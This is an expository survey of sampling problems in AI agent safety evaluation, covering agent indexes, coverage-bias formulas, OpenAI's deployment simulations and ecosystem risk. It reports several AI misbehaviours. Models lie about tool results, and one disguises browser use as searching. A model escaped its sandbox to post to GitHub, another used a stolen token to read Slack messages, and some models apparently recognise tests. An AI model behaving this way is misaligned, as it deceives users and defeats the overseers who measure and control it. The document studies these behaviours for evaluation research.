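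Each entry also covers many configurations. Users of Claude Code, for example, can choose any Claude model and decide how many actions to approve. For platforms where customers build agents, Staufer and colleagues described the most capable agent a customer could easily set up. This is a sensible way to document what a product can do, but it doesn't show what customers usually set up.

Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all the indexed agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This somewhat overstates the concentration, since five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China, and Chinese developers run their own models. They suggest that the concentration might simplify evaluation, because evaluators could focus on a handful of models. However, agents that share a model can have very different failure rates, as the HarnessRisk results showed. It is also uncertain whether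 agents outside the Index are as concentrated, because the impact criteria favour large, well-funded companies, and DeepSeek's models alone received nearly a third of OpenRouter's text requests in one week of November 2026.

Eight of the AI Agent Index's 45 fields concern safety, including safeguards, internal tests, outside tests and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries had no public information. The share with no public information was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. According to the index's *Further Details* page, developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to its model, for only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

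An empty field may mean only that a developer disclosed nothing. Developers disclosed internal safety results for five of the 30 agents, so anywhere from 5 to 30 may have been tested internally. Staufer and colleagues sent the developers their entries to correct, but only 23% replied. The response rate was higher for the 2024 edition, which covered 67 agents under broader criteria. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to the absence of academic groups that the new criteria excluded. If they are right, agent developers appeared less open because the list covered a different set of developers.

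### A frame of public code

Naik and colleagues instead propose grading released agents on how well they are engineered. Their AgentStripes method gives each agent 0 to 7 "stripes" by checking for safeguards such as limits on how long a run can continue. They have designed a study to test whether the grades predict failures but have not yet carried it out.

Naik and colleagues would build the study's sampling frame from every public repository that changed in the previous 12 months and declares that it uses one of four agent frameworks: LangGraph, LangChain, CrewAI or OpenAI's Agents SDK. They would exclude forks and archived projects. A program would then check that the code contains an agent, defined as a call to a model plus at least one component that acts on the model's output. Repositories with identical files would count once. If too many remained, they would draw a stratified sample,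 choosing projects at random within each framework so that a popular framework does not crowd out the others. They would publish how many repositories each step removed and compare the included repositories with the excluded ones.

The design's main advantage over the Index is that it has no popularity threshold. It also accounts for the fact that much public code does not run. An evaluator who skips agents that fail to start, without reporting it, is left with the better-engineered ones, which may also be safer. Naik and colleagues would examine the code of every sampled agent, then try to start each one in a standard container with dummy passwords and a simulated model. They would have grades for both the agents that start and those that don't, so they could measure how the two groups differ.

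Detecting agents automatically may be difficult. Naik and colleagues have so far applied their method to 30 popular Python repositories, which they picked by hand after reading the files. In a pilot run, an early version of their detector failed to recognise 16 of the 30 as agents. A revised version recognised all 30, but they had tuned it on those same repositories, so its error rate on others is unknown. A detector that missed half the agents in a frame of thousands would cause severe undercoverage, and the misses would go unnoticed because nobody would have read the files.

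It is also hard to tell from public code how people deploy it. Of the seven frameworks in the sample of 30, six fell short of the basic safety requirements, three of them only because a safeguard was off by default. LangGraph, for instance, offers a step in which a person approves the agent's actions, but developers have to switch it on. Many other repositories may have no users, since a recent change to the code shows only that somebody edited it.

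The two frames hardly overlap. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 23 are fully closed, so at most seven could appear in a frame of public code, and only if they use one of the four frameworks. Naik and colleagues would add private deployments as a separate group, with their owners' consent. That would help, but owners who agree to an inspection may well run safer agents than owners who refuse.

Naik and colleagues deal with change by tying each grade to one exact version of the code. The grade lapses with the next release, and anyone who wants to reuse a grade more than a year old must repeat the assessment. Grades that depend on test runs also lapse when the model behind the agent changes. Agent benchmarks could adopt the same rule, but most published failure rates for a product that updates every week would then already have expired.

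### How large the error can be

An incomplete list biases a failure rate in the same way as cut-off sampling. Write R_C for the failure rate of the agents on the list, R_U for that of the agents missing from it, and U for the share of all runs that the missing agents make. The rate over all runs is then

R = (1 − U) R_C + U R_U

and the coverage bias, R_C − R, is U (R_C − R_U), the uncovered share times the difference between the covered and uncovered rates. A statistician who sets a cut-off decides what to leave out and usually knows how big it is. With agents, nobody has measured either U or R_U.

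Suppose listed agents account for 70% of all runs, and 3 per 1,000 of their runs are unsafe, compared with 12 per 1,000 of the remaining runs. The true overall rate is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.7 per 1,000, nearly twice the estimate from listed agents alone.

More runs of listed agents would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate. With 10,000 independent runs, the 95% interval would be about 1.9 to 4.1 per 1,000, and with a million it would be 2.9 to 3.1. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 5.7.

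The uncovered share has to be measured as a share of runs rather than of agents. If the missing 30% of agents were mostly little-used projects that made only 5% of runs, the true rate would be 3.45 and the list would be off by 0.45. A short list of popular products may therefore cover a much larger share of runs than of agents.

Díaz and colleagues show how large coverage bias can be. Their dataset contains 116,211 repositories with code from agents, of which 2,807 have more than 100 stars. They checked the popular repositories and random samples from three bands of less popular ones for signs that a project manages its agents' work, such as files with rules for the agents. They then weighted the results to represent the whole dataset. Among the popular repositories, 65.3% had at least one such sign, compared with 21.7% of all repositories.

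A study of popular repositories alone would have overstated the figure by 43.6 percentage points. The formula gives the same result, because the less popular repositories make up 97.6% of the dataset and their rate is about 20.6%, so the bias is 0.976 × (65.3 − 20.6), or 43.6. Even the figure for the full dataset is probably too high for projects that use agents today, because every repository in it had adopted agents by July 2025, and Díaz and colleagues expect early adopters to be ahead in these practices too.

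These figures describe how projects manage agents, and Díaz and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether the practices prevent harm. The missing agents could fail more often than the listed ones if fewer people check their work, or less often if they have narrow jobs and few permissions. Without tests of some of the missing agents, we can only guess whether leaving them out makes deployed agents look more or less reliable than they are.

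### Bounds when the missing rate is unknown

An evaluator who cannot measure R_U can still say how far it could move the result. A failure rate can't be below 0 or above 1, so

(1 − U) R_C ≤ R ≤ (1 − U) R_C + U.

In the example, the true rate must lie between 2.1 per 1,000, if the missing agents never fail, and 302.1 per 1,000, if every missing run is unsafe. The lower bound is informative, but the upper bound is too high to be useful for rare failures. The gap between the bounds always equals the uncovered share, so only better coverage can narrow it without further assumptions.

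A modest assumption makes the upper bound much more useful. If the missing agents fail at most k times as often as the listed ones, then

R ≤ R_C [1 + U (k − 1)]

which gives 5.7 per 1,000 for k = 4 and 11.1 for k = 10. Readers who think that 4 is too optimistic can put in their own number. The calculation can also run backwards. If an insurer can tolerate 10 unsafe runs per 1,000, the missing agents would have to fail more than 26 times per 1,000, almost nine times the listed rate, before the total exceeded the limit. It may be easier to judge whether that is plausible than to estimate R_U directly.

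Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated bounds of this kind for missing test results. They ran 22 models on 300 of InjecAgent's planted attacks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid response in only 116 cases, and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Counting every invalid response as a successful attack lowers the figure to 12.3%, and counting every one as safe raises it to 73.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini gave 300 valid responses and resisted 87.3% of attacks, so it did better than Llama however one counts Llama's invalid responses. GPT-4.1's bounds were 81.0% and 87.7%, so whether it did better than o3-mini depends on how one counts its 20 invalid responses.

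### Combining two lists

Product lists and public code cover different agents, so using both should leave fewer out. But some agents appear in both. OpenAI's Codex, for example, is a product in the Index, and its harness code is also public. An evaluator who merges the two sets of results without removing duplicates will count such agents twice.

Suppose that agents found only on a product list make 300 million runs a year and fail 4 times per 1,000 runs, those found only in public code make 200 million and fail 12 times per 1,000, and those found in both make 300 million and fail 2 times per 1,000. The correct failure rate over these 800 million runs is 5.25 per 1,000. Adding the two sources together counts the agents found in both twice, which lowers the rate to 4.36 because those agents fail least often.

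The survey statistician H. O. Hartley worked out a standard solution in 1962. The evaluator draws a sample from each list, A and B, and finds out for every sampled agent whether it is also on the other list. This splits the population into agents only on A, agents only on B, and agents on both. Each sample gives its own estimate for the agents on both lists, and the evaluator takes a weighted average of the two. The estimated number of unsafe runs is

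Y = Y_A-only + Y_B-only + λ Y_both(A) + (1 − λ) Y_both(B)

where Y_both(A) is the estimate for the overlap from the sample of list A, Y_both(B) is the one from list B, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The overlap now counts once for any value of λ, and the result is most precise when the more precise estimate gets more weight. Doing the same for the total number of runs and dividing gives the failure rate.

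The method depends on matching each agent's entries across the two lists. An agent that appears as Moltbot on one list and OpenClaw on the other would look like two agents, each on only one list, and would be counted twice. The method also misses agents on neither list, which probably include most companies' internal agents.

The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many agents are on neither. Suppose one list has 200 agents, another has 150, and 60 are on both. If the lists were compiled independently, the first should contain about the same share of all agents as it does of the second list, which is 60/150, or 40%. The total would then be about 200/0.4 = 500 agents. The two lists together have 290 different agents, so about 210 would be on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many are in the next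 catch.

With agents, the estimate will usually be too low. Popular agents tend to get onto every list, and list makers copy from each other, as with the 83 research agents that came from existing lists. Both effects increase the overlap and make the lists look more complete than they are, so the figure of 210 missing agents in the example is best read as a minimum.

### What small panels do to findings

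Most benchmark builders test whichever models are convenient instead of sampling from a list of deployed agents. This can distort failure rates and create or hide relationships between results, such as one between a model's ability and its safety.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied whether four agent safety benchmarks could stand in for one another. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The researchers counted how many safe records each model correctly labeled safe and compared that number with its score on AgentHarm, where models score higher if they carry out less of a harmful task.

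On 18 models, the rank correlation between doing harm and treating harmless records as dangerous was +0.02. On the first seven models, it was −0.64. The models that did less harm there apparently also raised more false alarms, which would fit the familiar idea that safety brings excessive caution. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

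Two unrelated rankings of seven models will still show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about one time in four. Many benchmark papers test about seven models, so a fair number of the trade-offs and trends they report could be due to which models they happened to test.

Other correlations in the same study also changed when Wang and colleagues added models. In the table, "knowledge" means either MMLU, a general-knowledge test, or a combination of MMLU and a harder science test.

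| Correlation between | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Calling harmless records harmless, and avoiding harmful tasks | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| Calling harmless records harmless, and knowledge (MMLU) | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and knowledge (both tests) | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards, and knowledge (both tests) | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

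Wang and colleagues point out that the changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. With 18 models, the 95% confidence interval for the +0.02 runs from about −0.45 to +0.48, so a moderate trade-off could still exist. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave figures from −0.22 to +0.39. Models from the same company tend to resemble each other, so 18 models from eight developers provide less information than 18 unrelated ones.

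Adding models to a panel reduces the role of chance but does not make the panel representative. The full set of 22 models in the study included six from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere. The correlations for AgentHarm also exclude models that could not complete its tool calls. A panel of 200 models chosen in the same way would give a stable correlation for models of that kind, but the correlation might differ among the models people deploy. Even a stable correlation would require far more models than benchmarks now test. Naik and colleagues estimate that measuring a correlation of 0.3 to within 0.15 requires about 145 agents of each task type.

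One or two models are enough to show that two benchmarks can disagree, as with GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 in Li and colleagues' experiment. Llama 3.1 8B is another example. Of the 18 models, it did best on AgentHarm, with a safety score of 0.89, but worst at recognising harmless records, calling only 4% of them harmless. Estimating how often benchmarks disagree across deployed agents requires a sample of those agents.

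## Drawing test situations from real use

Even with a complete list of deployed agents, an evaluator would still have to decide what to give them to do. An agent's failure rate is an average over the situations it meets. If pᵢ(s) is the share of unit i's runs that take place in situation s, and gᵢ(s) is how often it fails there, then

fᵢ = Σₛ pᵢ(s) gᵢ(s)

and when benchmark makers write their own tasks, the mix they happen to write takes the place of pᵢ(s).

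That mix can be very far from real use. OpenAI keeps a set of hard prompts, collected because earlier models had handled them badly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's results on these prompts with its behaviour in ChatGPT. The model produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the hard prompts about violence, and disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of those about sex. In real conversations, 0.014% of all replies contained disallowed violent content and 0.11% contained disallowed sexual content. Disallowed sexual content was therefore about eight times as common as disallowed violent content in real use, despite its lower rate in the test.

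### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose testing a new model on conversations that people had with the previous one, a method they call deployment simulation. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, they picked users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, after software had removed identifying details. They kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message, discarded the rest, and had GPT-5.4 write a new reply.

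An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply for the known kinds, and the researchers used the share it flagged as their forecast. After GPT-5.4's release, they ran the same graders on real conversations with it and compared the share flagged with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 of which are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by falsely claiming to have finished a job. The researchers fixed their final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

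The new model writes only one reply, so the simulation cannot show how the user would have responded to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement. This finding may well hold for chat, but it seems less likely to hold for agents, because their early mistakes can affect everything they do afterwards.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Among the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI's hard prompts also cover, 13 real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the hard prompts predicted 7 (54%), which is about chance. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model scored zero and Williams and colleagues counted the tie as a miss. Only four of the 13 changes come from GPT-5.4, the one release whose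 forecasts were made without knowing the outcome. The simulation got all four right and the hard prompts got two.

A much cheaper way to forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation did not beat this overall. Williams and colleagues had registered their scoring rule in advance. If graders flag K of N real replies, a forecast rate p scores

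L(p) = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test for an improvement). The table gives some of the rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
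| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools (misreporting or inventing a tool's results) was excellent. Anyone who relied on the old rate would have missed a threefold increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas the old rate was off by a factor of about three.

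A few common behaviours determine the average score. Williams and colleagues first recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricating facts as 74 because of a copying error. With that figure, the simulation performed better than the old rates, though not significantly (p = 0.20). Correcting the figure to 267.7 made their method look worse.

Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and less accurate mainly where little changed. Large changes matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and using the old rates means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed.

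They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, pooled over three releases. This is weak evidence for the method, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The method's ability to detect some large changes before release, as it did with lying about tools, is better evidence. In hindsight, its audit would also have found calculator hacking before it appeared in GPT-5.1.

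### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people start using the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 in the simulator again, this time on conversations from its own deployment. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and A the actual rate. Then

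F/A = (F/S) × (S/A)

F and S come from the same model in the same simulator, so F/S reflects only the change in conversations. S and A come from the same model and the same period of use, so S/A reflects the simulator. (The two errors can partly cancel.)

The largest errors came mostly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed it, so if they are right, future forecasts should be much better.

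The small effect of changing traffic is less reassuring because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models in the same product, released a few months apart. A much more capable model may attract quite different requests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that could work alone for very long periods. This is the same model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them from posting, but this one spent an hour finding a way out. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

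OpenAI does not say whether those tests included a deployment simulation. Even if they did, old traffic would probably have contained few suitable situations, because people rarely give a day's work to a model that stops after ten minutes. OpenAI now says that tests should match real use in both the kind and length of work.

Traffic also changes while a model is in use. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during the same weeks, so users' behaviour may not explain all of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing conversations from the most recent weeks instead of a model's whole deployment.

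### Whether models can tell that they are in a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it treats what happens in a toy environment as unimportant. Either way, the measured failure rate would not apply to real use.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It also classed 98.9% to 100% of records from ordinary tests as tests. The ordinary tests included a public set of programming tasks, a mathematics competition and scenarios designed to elicit deception. They often contained simple giveaways, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called solution.py.

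A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. They found such remarks in 26.8% of runs on the scenarios about deception, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Benchmarks with fictional workplaces and staged temptations are much more like those scenarios than like real conversations, so their failure rates are the most open to the suspicion that the model behaved differently because it noticed the test.

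### What the traffic leaves out

The main study sampled only part of real use. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, programmers using OpenAI's API, and all Codex traffic. They also excluded OpenAI's employees, users who had opted out of sharing data, Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history), and conversations with attached files. They say their rates describe only the conversations that remained.

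This severely underrepresents agent use, because developers build and run agents through the API and Codex, and an attached file is often what an agent is supposed to work on. Some of the people left out may also differ from those included in ways that matter for ordinary chat. For example, someone may well turn on Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, and several of the 20 categories concern sensitive subjects.

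Checking the forecasts after release cannot reveal this error, because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the conversations they checked against. In the notation for incomplete lists, they compared a forecast of R_C with R_C itself, so the coverage bias, U (R_C − R_U), could be large even if every forecast were perfect.

Williams and colleagues sampled messages, so long conversations count for more, as long tasks do in a sample of tool calls. This weighting is correct for estimating a rate per reply, but not for estimating the share of conversations in which something goes wrong. They also sampled from only one developer, and combining results from several developers would require knowing each one's share of use.

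### Simulating the work of coding agents

Agents are harder to replay than chats because their next step depends on files, websites and other services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk the damage the test is meant to predict. In a separate study of about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools.

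Models are bad at simulating a tool's responses when they have nothing to base them on. The researchers gave the model simulating the tools a record of the original run, so that it could repeat real responses when the new agent issued the same commands. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated versions of a run and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

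That is a large improvement, though a judge's inability to spot a fake doesn't prove that agents fail equally often in both. Replaying GPT-5.4's own runs with GPT-5.4 provides more direct evidence, since the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real records. This sample also has a coverage problem, because it includes only runs for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, all of them from employees of an AI company.

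OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a newer use of the method, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged run, an employee had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

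The gap between the models is too large to be explained by chance, but the realism of the test is in more doubt than before. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several different models produced those records, so Astra may suspect tests more often than they did, in real work as well as in simulations. Only records of Astra's real work could settle this. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

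OpenAI treats the result as evidence about its own internal use and says it does not directly measure safety for outside customers. Each configuration encounters a different mix of situations, and the mix is unusual when the users are employees working on OpenAI's code with OpenAI's permissions.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers usually cannot see a developer's traffic, but they could use WildChat, the public collection of conversations from which Yu and colleagues took their figures on sexual content and self-harm. It contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish what they wrote.

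WildChat has obvious faults as a sampling frame for current use. Its contributors were volunteers who knew that others would read their conversations, and they were using much weaker models than today's. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) also report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and that in 3% the user only said hello.

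WildChat still worked better than one might expect. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new replies to 100,000 of its conversations. The rates of misbehavior in these replies differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic. For a given category of misbehavior, the replies correctly showed which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but it would mislead an evaluator in more than a third of comparisons.

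The substitute is weakest for agents. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting whether a job is finished, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, since most categories had average errors within a factor of three. Even so, larger errors are to be expected when almost nobody in the frame was using an agent. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of agents' work, gathered with consent and checked against developers' private data. Until these exist, outside evaluators have no tested substitute for agent traffic.

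### Favouring severe situations

Some researchers think benchmarks should not copy the mix of situations found in real use. Most real requests are harmless, so most runs in a representative sample would test situations where little can go wrong. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its own experiments could detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages, and that deliberate attacks on the model and tests aimed at rare dangers are still necessary.

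Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, propose a different rule for choosing situations as part of their Holographic Agent Assessment Framework (HAAF). An evaluator should choose the set of scenarios Q that maximises

α Cov(Q) + β Risk(Q) + η Comp(Q) − γ Red(Q)

Cov measures how much of the range of possible situations the set covers, and Risk measures how much weight it gives to situations with serious consequences. Comp rewards scenarios that combine several pressures, such as a deadline, a broken tool and a planted instruction, because many real failures come from such combinations. Red penalises near-duplicates. Qi and colleagues offer the formula as a principle rather than a fixed procedure. The evaluator chooses the four coefficients, so two careful evaluators could build quite different tests.

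Qi and colleagues explain that weighting each scenario in proportion to how often it occurs makes the score an estimate of average behaviour in deployment. Giving severe scenarios extra weight makes it an assessment of risk rather than an estimate of that average.

Their demonstration tested 13 models with five simulated tools on 100 invented scenarios, each with a severity from 1 to 5. In one scenario, the user says that the legal department wants material sent to an outside auditor by the end of the week. Each model's score is the total severity of the scenarios it failed, divided by the total severity of all 100. The scores ranged from 0.153 for GLM-5 to 0.587 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

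The scores depend heavily on the mix of scenarios. Qwen3-32B failed 36 of the 40 scenarios about unauthorised actions and socially harmful requests and passed the other 60, so its failure rate, without severity weights, is 36%. If only 10 of the 100 scenarios had been of those two kinds, the same behaviour would have produced a 9% failure rate. Qi and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves rather than drawing them from records of use. They say a full version would need evidence from deployment logs and incident reports.

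An evaluator might want to test both randomly chosen runs and deliberately selected dangerous situations. Suppose an agent meets a dangerous combination of pressures in one run out of 1,000 and fails 40% of the time when it does, but fails only 0.1% of the time in all other runs. Its overall failure rate is 0.14%, so 10,000 randomly chosen runs would contain about 14 failures. If the developer halved the failure rate in the dangerous situations, the same number of runs would contain about 12, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a test of 500 dangerous situations, failures would fall from about 200 to 100, but the evaluator could not use that test to estimate the overall rate without also knowing how common such situations are.

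A sample of typical traffic measures how often an agent fails in use. But a developer deciding whether to trust the agent with, say, a live database needs to know how it behaves when a failure would do the most harm, and a sample that favours severe and combined pressures shows this.

The choice between real and invented situations may matter less for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll ran models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long scenarios to test for high-stakes misbehaviour. For the 11 models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.973. Newer models tended to do better in both sets of results, which would produce some of this agreement by itself. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common failings, such as complying too readily, may affect Petri's overall scores more than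 the grave misbehaviour it is meant to find. In that case, the two rankings would agree because both mostly measure ordinary failures.

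## How the choice of population changes estimates of ecosystem risk

Ecosystem risk is the expected harm from all deployed agents together, including harm from many of them failing at once. A hypothetical ecosystem of three models illustrates how the choice of population affects estimates of this risk. Model A is a frontier model, model B is mid-priced, and model C is cheap and handles most of the tasks.

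| Model | Share of all runs | Failures per 1,000 of its own runs | Failures per 1,000 runs of the ecosystem | Harm per failure | Harm per 1,000 runs of the ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 30% | 4 | 1.2 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 60% | 10 | 6.0 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 100% | | 7.3 | | 22 |

Testing only the frontier model gives a rate of 1 failure per 1,000 runs. Testing all three models gives a simple average of 5 per 1,000 and an average weighted by use of 7.3. All three estimates could come from the same tasks, scorer and runs, so better measurement would not make them agree. A million runs across the ecosystem would produce 7,300 failures, but applying the frontier model's rate would give an estimate of 1,000.

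### Weighting failures by severity

The last two columns of the table account for the harm each failure does, in arbitrary units. Failures of A do the most harm because, in this example, people give A their most sensitive jobs. C causes 82% of the failures, yet A causes 45% of the harm (10 of 22 units). Halving C's failure rate would prevent three failures and three units of harm per 1,000 runs, while halving A's would prevent only 0.05 failures but five units of harm.

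So an evaluator who cares about total harm has good reason to test the frontier model closely, even though it does only a tenth of the work. But this depends heavily on the average harm per failure being 100 units. With 10 units, A would cause 8% of the harm, and with 1,000 it would cause 89%. Such averages are hard to estimate because one disaster can outweigh thousands of minor failures.

A's failures are also rare, which makes its share of the harm hard to measure. Suppose an evaluator runs A 1,000 times and sees one failure, as its true rate predicts. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is then about 0.03 to 5.6 per 1,000, so A could contribute anywhere from 0.3 to 56 units of harm, even if the harm per failure were known exactly. If C fails 10 times in 1,000 runs, the range for its harm is only about 3 to 11 units.

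### Oversight and shifting shares

Suppose that 80% of C's runs are supervised and fail 4 times per 1,000, while the other 20% are unsupervised and fail 34 times per 1,000. C's overall rate is still 10 per 1,000. A benchmark that tested only supervised runs would give C the same failure rate as B, and its usage-weighted estimate for the ecosystem would be 3.7 per 1,000 instead of 7.3.

The unsupervised runs of C are 12% of all runs and cause 56% of all failures. An evaluator who tested only the unsupervised form of C would make the opposite mistake and estimate 21.7 failures per 1,000. This could happen because automated benchmarks often switch off approval steps. In both cases the error comes only from the choice of configuration, since the usage shares are correct.

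Changes in what people use can also hide improvements in the models. Suppose that a year later every model's failure rate has fallen by 10%, to 0.9, 3.6 and 9 per 1,000, but more work has moved to the cheap model, so the shares of work are now 5%, 15% and 80%. The ecosystem's failure rate has still risen, from 7.3 to about 7.8 per 1,000.

Statisticians call this a composition effect. Writing u and f for the old shares and rates, and u′ and f′ for the new ones, the change splits into two parts:

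R′ − R = Σᵢ uᵢ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ) + Σᵢ (u′ᵢ − uᵢ) f′ᵢ

The improvement in the models lowers the rate by 0.73, and the move to C raises it by about 1.22. A frontier benchmark or an unweighted average of the three models would show only the improvement.

If harm per failure stays the same, total harm per 1,000 runs falls from 22 units to 14.4, because less work goes to A, whose failures do the most harm. That drop could easily be misleading, because C's failures will do more damage than before if it has taken over some of A's sensitive jobs. Raising C's harm per failure from 1 unit to 2 would bring the total back up to 21.6, erasing nearly all of the apparent reduction.

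### Why an average is not enough

The estimates so far have all been averages, which don't show how many agents fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies each deploy an agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given month. The expected number of failures is 10 a month. If the agents fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, and a month with 100 failures will practically never happen. If they all share a flaw that something triggers in 1% of months, all 1,000 agents fail in those months and none fail in the others. The mean is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 99.

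Most real cases must lie between these extremes. If p is each agent's chance of failing, N the number of agents and ρ the average correlation between two agents' failures, the variance of the number of failures is

N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32. An evaluator comparing two agents at a time would probably never notice a correlation of 0.01.

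Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of agents that fail:

p(1 − p) [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

As the number of agents grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero, but ρ does not, so the variance never falls below ρ p(1 − p). *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of floor for the errors of AI traders in a financial market. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses invented numbers to apply the idea to fleets of agents that share one model. Faults in individual agents' setups average out over a large fleet, but a fault in the shared model affects every agent at once.

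If simultaneous failures do more damage than the same number spread out over time, correlation matters even to someone who only wants to know the expected harm. Suppose that security teams can contain 50 failures a month, that each contained failure does 1 unit of harm, and that every further failure does 10. With independent failures, the expected monthly harm is about 10 units. With the shared flaw, there is a 1% chance of 9,550 units of harm, so the expected harm is 95.5 units, even though the average failure rate is the same.

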